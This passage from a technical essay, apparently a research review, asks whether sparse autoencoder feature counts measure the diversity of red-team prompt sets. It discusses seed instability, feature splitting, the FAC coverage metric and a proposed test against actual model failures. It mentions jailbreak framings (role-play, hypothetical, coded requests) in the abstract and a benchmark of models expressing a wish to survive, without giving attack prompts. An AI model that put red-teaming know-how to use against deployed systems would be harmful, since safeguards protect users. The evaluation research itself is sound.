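Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other dictionaries, and stable if it reappears in at least 95%. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Unstable features also had more to do with spelling. Automatic descriptions used "substring" for 39% of unstable features and 11% of stable ones, and "phrase" for 4% of unstable features and 32% of stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy.

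Unstable features also contributed little to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed features from the rebuilt activations and fed the result back into GPT-2. Removing unstable features had much less effect than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to make up for the difference in frequency.

The unstable features are more than noise, because together they span much the same part of activation space from run to run, even though their individual directions change with the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each dictionary divides this region differently. In a test with 100 known features in 32 dimensions, they placed 20 in a single plane. TopK dictionaries found the other 80 in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

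The test shows that this mechanism can produce unstable features, but the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker. The unstable directions in GPT-2 had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable directions. A random direction would have about 60% of its squared length inside any fixed 450-dimensional subspace, so some of the agreement between seeds would occur by chance.

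### Unstable features do not imply unstable counts

A prompt set can activate the same number of features in two dictionaries that have no features in common. Suppose one dictionary has three features in a plane, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three in the same plane, at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No feature in one matches a feature in the other, because the closest pairs across the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.5. If only the strongest feature is active on each prompt, three prompts at 20, 140 and 260 degrees activate three features in either dictionary.

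The number of features a prompt set activates can also change. Three prompts at 10, 50 and 110 degrees activate two features in the first dictionary but only one in the second. Such gains and losses should partly cancel over thousands of features, but they may not affect two prompt sets equally.

No published study appears to have measured how much the feature count or coverage of a fixed prompt set varies when only the dictionary's seed changes. Joshi and colleagues plotted, for five dictionaries, the share of features that prompts activate at least once, but their error bars show variation between random draws of prompts, not between seeds.

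*PhysSAE* (2026) offers some indirect evidence that a summary score can be stable when the features are not. In networks that solve physics equations, it found an average similarity of only about 0.35 between matched features from different dictionary seeds. However, a score measuring how localized the physical information was remained stable across networks that started from different seeds. This doesn't settle the question for prompt sets, because the score is not a feature count and the study tested its stability by varying the network's seed.

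Chanin compared four similar dictionary designs, each trained with three seeds, on standard tests of dictionary quality. On several tests, the best design was different for each seed. This is a reason for caution, but a red team has an advantage over Chanin because it can measure both of its prompt sets on the same dictionary.

### Comparing two prompt sets over several seeds

A team should therefore run both prompt sets through each dictionary and look at the difference, instead of comparing the two ranges of scores. Take two new prompt sets of equal size, A and B, and five dictionaries that differ only in their seed:

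| Seed | Set A | Set B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,100 | 4,220 | 120 |
| 2 | 4,250 | 4,340 | 90 |
| 3 | 4,400 | 4,530 | 130 |
| 4 | 4,500 | 4,590 | 90 |
| 5 | 4,600 | 4,740 | 140 |
| Average | 4,370 | 4,484 | 114 |

B's count is higher than A's in every dictionary, by 114 features on average. The ranges of the two counts overlap almost completely, and A's count with seed 5 is higher than B's with seeds 1 to 4, because the seed changes each count by up to about 500. But it moves both counts together, so it hardly affects the difference.

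The gain in precision comes from the covariance term in

$$\text{Var}(B-A) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)$$

Across seeds, the two counts have standard deviations of about 199 and 206, but the standard deviation of their difference is only 23. With five seeds, the standard error of B's average lead is 23/√5, or about 10, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 85 to 143. If the team wrongly treated the ten counts as independent, the interval would run from about −180 to 410, and the team could not distinguish B's lead from noise.

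Five seeds are few, and the narrow interval assumes the differences are roughly normally distributed. Without that assumption, if each set were equally likely to lead in any one dictionary, the same set would lead in all five with probability 1/16.

The interval covers only variation due to the seed, so it does not show whether other prompts from the same two sources would give the same result. To include that uncertainty, the team can draw random samples of prompts from each set, measure both samples on all five dictionaries and repeat. B's lead is only 2.6% of A's count, so even if it is real, it could be too small to matter.

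If A had scored higher with some seeds and B with others, the team would have had no firm basis for ranking them. A team with only one dictionary can't tell whether its ranking would change with the seed.

### Feature splitting

When a larger dictionary divides a broad feature into several narrow ones, researchers call it feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for question marks, periods and commas. A prompt set that uses all three would activate one feature in the small dictionary and three in the large one.

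Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether larger dictionaries only split existing features or also find new ones. They inserted features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction had captured something the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse mostly repeated what was already there. They found both kinds in dictionaries for GPT-2. The Matryoshka paper cites a finding that, when a dictionary doubles in size, only a third of the features in the larger one represent new concepts.

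Large dictionaries can also merge independent concepts. Leask and colleagues describe a small dictionary with three features for colors and three for shapes, in which a blue square activates two features. A larger dictionary could have nine features, one for each combination of color and shape, so that a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favors the combined features, even though color and shape are independent.

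This can reverse the ranking of two prompt sets. Suppose the colors are three topics (fraud, theft and hacking) and the shapes are three framings (role-play, a hypothetical question and coded text). Each set has four prompts:

- **Set C** has two role-plays about fraud, one hypothetical question about theft and one coded request about hacking.
- **Set D** has a role-play and a hypothetical question about fraud, and the same two framings for theft.

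| Dictionary | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|
| Six separate features | 6 | 4 |
| Nine combined features | 3 | 4 |

C leads with the small dictionary because it covers every topic and framing, but D leads with the large one because it contains more combinations. Dividing by the size of the dictionary would not change either ranking.

Leask and colleagues also trained a second dictionary on the decoder directions of the first, to see whether its features could be broken down further. A feature for Einstein separated into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that no dictionary size gives the one correct list of features, and recommend trying several sizes to find one that suits the task.

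### How much the size changes the count

*ELROND* (2026) shows how large the effect can be. It trained dictionaries of six sizes on the same 50,000 vectors from an image-generating model, always with 32 active features per vector, and counted the features that at least one vector activated. Four of the sizes show the pattern:

| Dictionary size | Features activated | Share of the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
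| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

Between the smallest and largest dictionaries, the count rises sixfold while coverage falls to about a fifth of its starting value. Researchers could therefore make the same inputs look more or less diverse by choosing a different dictionary, and the direction of the change would depend on whether they reported the count or coverage. These figures come from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes, and all the gradients concerned one concept. The figures for a language model's activations would be different.

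*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compares the dependence on dictionary size to measuring a coastline, which gets longer as the ruler gets shorter. The paper uses an effective number of features based on how strongly each one activates. In a small network trained on a simple task, this number kept growing with the dictionary when the sparsity penalty was weak, but leveled off when the penalty was stronger. An effective number with a suitable penalty may therefore depend less on dictionary size than a simple count, but nobody has shown that it levels off for a large language model.

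The number of active features per token also affects splitting. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) measured how well a single feature could detect words starting with "a". Detection got worse as dictionaries grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The decline disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were given the same sparsity as the largest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features causes much of the splitting.

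Bereska and colleagues say that comparisons are still valid when all the settings are the same. This is easy to arrange for two prompt sets and one target model. A team can also repeat the comparison with two or three dictionary sizes and report whether the ranking changes.

### Training or choosing more stable dictionaries

Training several dictionaries with different seeds is the most direct way to measure the effect of the seed, but it also takes the most compute. Public collections may not be a substitute. For example, Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, so we can't measure the seed's effect by comparing them.

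Lim and colleagues offer a way to find stable features with less compute. They trained a classifier on six statistics from a single dictionary, including how often a feature is active and how close it is to its ten nearest neighbors. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the classifier ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% using frequency alone. Features in crowded parts of the dictionary were more likely to reappear than isolated ones, which the researchers had not expected. The classifier also worked on GPT-2 after they rescaled the statistics, though less well (77%). The researchers tested it only on small models and TopK dictionaries, and it predicts whether features will reappear, not how much a count will vary.

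A team could leave unstable features out of the count. This would remove many features for fragments of words, which a red team can activate without a new idea, but it would also remove rare features, including some that distinguish unusual attacks. The number removed depends on the cutoff. In the dictionaries from Gerasimov and colleagues, dropping features that reappear in at most 5% of runs removes about a tenth of the features, while keeping only those that reappear in at least 95% removes about half. The milder filter is safer, and the team should read some of the prompts that activate the features it drops.

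Pooling keeps features from several seeds, most simply by combining the dictionaries and removing near-duplicates. The pool can become very large. If 35% of the features in each of Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries are unique to it, those features alone would number about 103,000, or about three times the size of one dictionary. Many of them may divide the same region of activation space in different ways, so a prompt set could activate more features without being more varied.

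Gerasimov and colleagues instead built a dictionary of the original size from the pooled features that reappeared most often, then trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and scored slightly higher on probing and automatic descriptions, but slightly lower on two less reliable tests. A dictionary built from the features that reappeared least often did much worse. Choosing the most common features makes the dictionary more stable but, like a stable-feature count, favors familiar concepts. The brief training also made some of the selected features less stable.

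Two training methods from 2026 try to make single dictionaries more consistent. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder with a search for the best coefficients for each activation. Matched features from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.84 across two language models and two image models. This is 17.6% above the average of six existing designs but only 1.9% above the best of them. The consistency of the coefficients improved more, by 13.3% over the best existing design. This improvement matters more for a feature count because the coefficients determine which features are active. The method takes more compute to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

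*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) keeps the encoder but requires the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1. This removes some of the freedom that lets different seeds reach different solutions. On Gemma 2 2B, the constraint made dictionaries more similar across seeds and left almost no dead features, without adding any settings to tune.

Neither study measured whether its method makes the feature counts of prompt sets more stable. More consistent dictionaries could also all miss the same concepts. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of an earlier design, the archetypal SAE, to runs that shared part of their starting state. A team that tests several seeds should therefore check that the whole starting state differs between runs, including any directions that the software takes from the data.

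## Whether internal diversity predicts anything that text diversity misses

Even if a feature count held steady across seeds and dictionary sizes, a red team would have no reason to use it if a text score that takes less compute predicted failures just as well. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a prompt set's feature count predicts how many distinct failures the prompts trigger in a language model. The nearest evidence comes from training data, where Li and colleagues compared a feature-based score with ten others based on text or embeddings.

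### How Feature Activation Coverage works

Feature Activation Coverage (FAC) is a percentage of the features relevant to one task. Li and colleagues calculated it in four steps:

1. They trained a dictionary on the middle layer of the target model, using about 711,000 queries from collections of chat and instruction data.
2. For each text, they took every feature's highest coefficient on any token, skipping the fixed opening of the chat template. A feature is active on the text if this value exceeds a threshold δ, which is zero by default.
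3. For each feature, GPT-4o mini read the ten passages that activated it most strongly, summarized them and judged whether the feature was relevant to the task.
4. They found which relevant features a reference corpus activated. The corpus combined HH-RLHF and HelpSteer2, two collections of chatbot conversations with human preference ratings.

If F(D) is the set of relevant features that a dataset D activates, and F(R) is the set that the reference corpus R activates, then

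$$\text{FAC} = \frac{|F(D)|}{|F(R)|}$$

As written, the ratio could exceed 100%, because a dataset might activate relevant features that the corpus does not. This can't happen at a threshold of zero, because the passages used for labeling come from the corpus, so every labeled feature is active there. For the same reason, adding a kind of content that the corpus lacks does not raise FAC.

For detecting toxic queries, GPT-4o mini accepted a feature for questions about whom to rob and rejected one for the word "According". It also accepted a feature for cheating on exams, which many people would not call toxic. Li and colleagues report that the labels largely agree with human judgments, but many of the labels are tentative. The published coverage figures for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct divide by 214 features, of which 65 are labeled "yes", 38 "probably" and more than half (111) "maybe".

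The 214 features are only the relevant ones that the reference corpus activated and the starting training data did not, so the published percentages measure how much of that gap the new data filled. To measure how much its whole prompt set covers, a red team would need to divide by the total number of relevant features.

### The argument from theory

Li and colleagues justify FAC with an upper bound on the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on the real task. Part of the bound depends on how far the features in the training data differ from those in the task, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. To simplify the calculation, they treat all activated features as equally common. The divergence is then infinite if the training data lack even one relevant feature. Otherwise, it is the logarithm of |F(D)|/|F(R)|,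 which is zero when the two sets of features are the same.

This is a reason to fill gaps, but it doesn't rank two incomplete datasets, because missing one feature and missing 200 both give infinity. A smoothed version removes the infinity and adds a penalty proportional to the number of missing features. But it is still only an upper bound on the error, so it can fall while the error stays the same. The full bound also has a term for differences between texts that activate the same features. FAC leaves out that term, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can be large.

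### The correlation with toxicity detection

To test FAC, Li and colleagues trained a model to detect toxic queries on each of eight synthetic datasets, seven from existing methods and one from their own. They tested each model on ToxicChat, a set of 2,853 real user queries of which 7.33% are toxic, and measured the area under its precision–recall curve (AUPRC). A model that ranks every toxic query above every harmless one scores 100%, and random guessing scores about 7%.

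The table gives the correlation between AUPRC and some of the diversity scores. Pearson's correlation measures how well a straight line fits the points, and Spearman's uses only their rank order.

| Score | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| FAC | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Entropy of n-grams | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Mean cosine distance between embeddings | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Entropy across clusters of embeddings | 0.16 | −0.07 |
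| Distinct-2 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Distinct-1 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| Distinct-2 for parts of speech | −0.66 | −0.43 |

FAC's lead is large and doesn't depend on the set that Li and colleagues built to raise FAC. Across the other seven sets, the correlation is still about 0.96.

These correlations rest on only eight points, however. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.95, and from −0.23 to 0.91 for n-gram entropy. Eight unrelated pairs would give a correlation beyond 0.71 in either direction about 5% of the time, so only the correlation of 0.95 differs reliably from zero. Li and colleagues suggest that the negative correlations arise because varied wording adds noise to the training data, but these correlations are too uncertain to need an explanation. The comparison also leaves out the Vendi score, a stronger baseline than mean distance.

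### Relevance or variety

FAC counts only features connected with toxicity, while the scores it outperformed count variety of any kind. Suppose one dataset contains 100 queries about burglary, fraud and threats, and another contains 100 about cooking, travel and sport. The second could easily be more varied in wording and subject, but the first would train a better toxicity detector. FAC would predict this correctly because it measures relevance as well as diversity. A fairer comparison would use a text score limited to the toxic queries, or a count of the harmful subjects in each dataset.

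Another experiment separates internal diversity from text diversity better, because all the added data concerned toxicity. Li and colleagues wrote new training examples for the features that the starting data missed. A language model first generated a few texts from each feature's description. The researchers picked one that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, then showed both to the same language model as a guide for writing more. They kept only the texts that activated the feature.

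With new examples for 30% of the missing features, AUPRC was 45.6%. It rose to 46.6% with 60% of the features and 49.1% with all of them. AUPRC also rose with coverage when the number of new examples was fixed at 200, so the extra data alone does not explain the gain. Adding more examples of the same features helped much less. Going from one example per feature to five, which increased the total from about 200 to about 1,000, raised AUPRC only from 49.1% to 49.9%.

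This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers changed the coverage themselves. Coverage had a similar effect on other tasks. On AlpacaEval 2, the win rate rose from 10.2% with 30% of the features to 21.3% with all of them. In a test of steering the model's tendency to flatter users, the score rose from 6.0 to 40.7, but the lower score had a standard deviation of 28.4, so the result is weak evidence of the effect's size.

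However, each added feature also brought in a new subject, such as burglary or cheating on exams. Someone who counted the subjects in the generated queries might have predicted the same improvement without looking inside the model. The experiment shows that varied, relevant data works better than repetitive data, but it doesn't show that the variety has to be measured internally.

The benefit was also much smaller for reasoning. Training on data chosen by FAC raised accuracy on the GSM8K math problems by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points across three models. On the LiveCodeBench programming test, the gain was zero to 1.5 points. Li and colleagues suggest that such skills depend on processing spread over several layers, which features from one layer may not capture. If so, a single-layer feature count could also miss differences between attacks that work through a long chain of steps.

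### How the threshold changes coverage

The percentage depends heavily on how strong an activation has to be to count. Li and colleagues measured two versions of their synthetic data at six thresholds, always dividing by the same 214 features. The two-step version used the pairs of strong and weak examples, and the one-step version used only the feature descriptions.

| Threshold | Two-step data | One-step data |
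|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 69.6% |
| 0.5 | 49.5% | 45.3% |
| 1 | 45.8% | 41.1% |
| 1.5 | 44.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 40.7% | 31.8% |
| 4 | 18.2% | 9.4% |

The same two-step data covers most of the features at a threshold of 0 but less than a fifth of them at a threshold of 4. Much of the drop occurs between 0 and 0.5, so many of the activations counted at 0 are weak. A coverage figure such as 81.8% is almost meaningless without its threshold.

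The ranking is more stable, since the two-step data leads at every threshold, but the size of its lead varies. At a threshold of zero, it activates 175 features to the other dataset's 149 (17% more), and at 4 it activates 39 to the other's 20 (nearly twice as many). The sweep covers only these two closely related datasets, so it doesn't show whether the ranking of the eight training sets, and therefore the correlation of 0.95, would hold at a higher threshold.

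Raising the threshold did not produce better training targets either. Li and colleagues used the threshold to decide which features were missing. A threshold of 0 identified 214 missing features and led to the best AUPRC, 49.1%, while a threshold of 1 identified 108 and led to 44.2%. The lower threshold also produced more training examples, so its higher AUPRC doesn't show that weak activations are meaningful.

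Coverage is even less reliable when few features are relevant. Every published coverage figure for the flattery test is a multiple of 20%, which suggests that only five features were relevant. The figures for a similar test, of whether a model expresses a wish to survive, are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests seven features. Gaining or losing one feature would then change coverage by 20 percentage points in the first test and about 14 in the second.

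### Features compared with clusters and gradients

Li and colleagues also tested whether clusters of activations could guide the writing of new data as effectively as features do. They grouped the model's own activations with K-means and wrote new examples for clusters that contained few examples. As another comparison, they wrote examples for features chosen at random from the dictionary.

| How they chose what to write | AUPRC |
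|---|---|
| No added data | 39.0% |
| Underrepresented clusters | 45.6% |
| Random features | 50.6% |
| Relevant features missing from the data | 62.6% |

Randomly chosen features beat clusters by 5 points, and choosing relevant, missing features added another 12. The relevance labels therefore contributed more than the switch from clusters to features, but nobody tested clusters limited to relevant ones. Each feature also has a written description, which gives the language model something specific to write about. This helps when generating data but not when scoring a finished prompt set.

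Differences in training may explain part of the gains. The 62.6% comes from LoRA, which adjusts the whole model through a small number of added parameters. When Li and colleagues trained only a classifier on top of the unchanged model, the same data gave 49.1%. The baseline is 39.0% in both cases, identical to two decimal places, so the researchers may have reused it from one setting in the other. If the figure for clusters came from training only the classifier, features would lead clusters by 3.5 points, not 17.

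Li and colleagues also prove that counting features measures coverage exactly, while counting clusters only approximates it. The proof is correct, but its conclusion follows from defining coverage as the share of relevant features activated. If they had defined coverage by clusters, the feature count would be the approximation. The proof doesn't show which count goes with better training or with more failures found.

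Features should still be tested against simpler uses of the same activations, because linear classifiers beat them in Chanin and colleagues' spelling test.

Prismatic Synthesis, one of the seven existing methods in the comparison, uses a different internal measure, based on gradients, which describe how training on an example would change the model's parameters. It generates examples in regions where the existing gradients are sparse. With only the classifier trained, its data gave an AUPRC of 45.4%, the best of the seven but just 0.4 points ahead of Evol-Instruct, which doesn't use the model's internals. On a test of judging which of two replies people prefer, it came fifth of the seven. Because gradients describe the effect of training, they are better suited to choosing training data than to measuring a red team's prompts.

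### Whether the features must come from the target

The main argument for an internal score is that it reflects how the target model represents the prompts. Li and colleagues tested this directly for training data, and the result was unfavorable. They took features from Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, used each model to write examples for the missing features, and trained each model on the results. Their design lets us compare the trained model's own features with those of the other two for each combination of writer and trained model.

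In all nine combinations, features from a model other than the one being trained gave the best AUPRC. For example, when Llama wrote the examples and Qwen was trained on them, Qwen's own features led to 64.5%, Mistral's to 66.1% and Llama's to 68.2%. Some of the differences between sources are under one point and could be noise, but the same result in all nine combinations makes it unlikely that a model's own features are the best guide.

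The sources also offered different numbers of missing features: 214 for Llama, 301 for Qwen and 1,584 for Mistral. Having more features may explain why Mistral's worked best for training Llama, but not why Llama's, the fewest, usually worked best for the other two. Li and colleagues attribute the different numbers to how much safety training each model had received, but each model also had its own dictionary, so the differences could come from either or both.

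Yang and colleagues' feature-based selection also worked when the dictionary came from a model other than the one being trained. The method in *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (2026) by default trains a sparse autoencoder on the output of CLIP, an external model that represents images and text, but it can use the trained model's own representation instead. A red team could likewise train a dictionary on external embeddings. This would show whether any advantage of counting features comes from the target's activations or from dividing texts into features.

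The target's own features could matter more for finding failures than they did for training, though this is an untested guess. Many models could represent toxicity well because it is a property of the query. Whether a jailbreak works depends on the target model, and a prompt that breaks Llama may do nothing to Qwen.

### A test on actual failures

The test needs many prompt sets, because a handful is too few to tell which score predicts failures better. If a score's true correlation with failures is around 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 with eight sets, and from about 0.34 to 0.63 with 100. The sets should share no prompts and come from many sources, including people and several kinds of automated attacker.

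Each set should have the same number of prompts, the same mix of harmful subjects and similar prompt lengths, so that none of these could explain a link between feature counts and failures. The sets should differ in their range of attack techniques, from one template used throughout to dozens of different ideas. The team should also run a small trial to check that the scores are not near their maximum. Joshi and colleagues found that several dictionaries for the first layer reached more than 99% coverage with enough prompts, while those for deeper layers stayed lower.

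The team then runs every prompt through the target the same number of times and collects the harmful replies. Judges see the prompts and replies, but not the activations or any diversity score, and group the harmful replies by kind of failure. At least two judges should work separately so the team can measure how often they agree.

Judges who read text may group failures by wording, which would favor the text scores. To avoid this, the team could also group failures by whether the same training fixes them. The team would train a copy of the target to refuse the prompts in one group, then check whether the prompts in another group still work. If they stop working, the two groups probably share a weakness and should count as one. This takes far more compute, so the team might test only a sample of the groups.

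Sets also differ in how often their prompts succeed. Suppose one set produces 80 failures of eight kinds, and another produces 20 failures of six kinds. The first set has more kinds, but it also has four times as many failures. The team should report both the total number of kinds, which is what it ultimately wants, and the expected number of kinds in a random draw of 20 failures from each set. The rarefaction formula for features gives this expected number, with failures in place of prompts.

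### Comparing the scores as predictors

The team should compare distinct-n, the Vendi score on external embeddings, the number of clusters reached and the feature count, with and without a relevance filter. Each score involves choices, such as a layer or a threshold, which the team should make using half of the sets. It should then measure the predictions on the other half, whose failures it has not yet examined. Splitting by source would be stricter, because a score could otherwise do well just by tracking which attacker wrote a set.

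A high correlation for the feature count would not be enough, since the text scores might predict the same failures. Let r with subscripts F, E and K be the correlations between the feature count (F), an embedding score (E) and the number of kinds of failure (K). The correlation between F and K that remains after allowing for E is

$$r_{FK \cdot E} = \frac{r_{FK} - r_{FE}\, r_{EK}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{FE}^2)(1 - r_{EK}^2)}}$$

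The feature count can be useful even if it is a weaker predictor than the embedding score. Suppose the feature count has a correlation of 0.6 with the number of kinds of failure, and the embedding score has a correlation of 0.7. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.85 with each other, the partial correlation between the feature count and the number of kinds of failure, controlling for the embedding score, is 0.01, so the feature count adds almost nothing. If the two scores have a correlation of only 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.49, and a team would learn a good deal by computing both.

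Three controls would help to explain a positive result:

- **A partly random dictionary.** The team repeats the feature count with a dictionary whose encoder directions stayed random during training.
- **A dictionary for external embeddings.** It should have the same size and number of active features as the target's dictionary, so that the main difference is the source of the vectors.
- **Added paraphrases.** The team replaces part of each set with rewordings of the remaining prompts and measures everything again. Judges should check the new failures too, because a rewording occasionally exposes a different weakness.

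Paraphrases matter because a score can predict failures well in ordinary sets and still be easy to inflate, as RACC's was on one benchmark.

| Result on the unseen half | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The feature count adds nothing to the text and embedding scores | The team can use the cheaper scores and doesn't need the target's activations |
| Clusters predict as well as features | The activations help, but the dictionary isn't needed |
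| The partly random dictionary predicts as well as the trained one | The activations help, but the learned features do not |
| The dictionary for external embeddings predicts as well as the target's | Dividing texts into features helps, but the features need not come from the target |
| Paraphrases raise the feature count but not the number of kinds of failure | The count partly measures wording, and an attacker trained to raise it would probably exploit this |
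| The feature count improves the predictions and passes all three controls | A red team has good reason to measure diversity inside this target |

The test would finally use several target models. Only a score that depends on the target, such as a feature count, could predict that a prompt set will find 12 kinds of failure in one model and five in another. Because the models' dictionaries differ, the team would rank the sets by feature count within each model, then check whether a model's own ranking predicts its failures better than another model's ranking does. Li and colleagues' three-model design would work here, with failures as the outcome. If a model's own features did no better than another model's, as in their training experiments, the main argument for reading the target's activations would fail.
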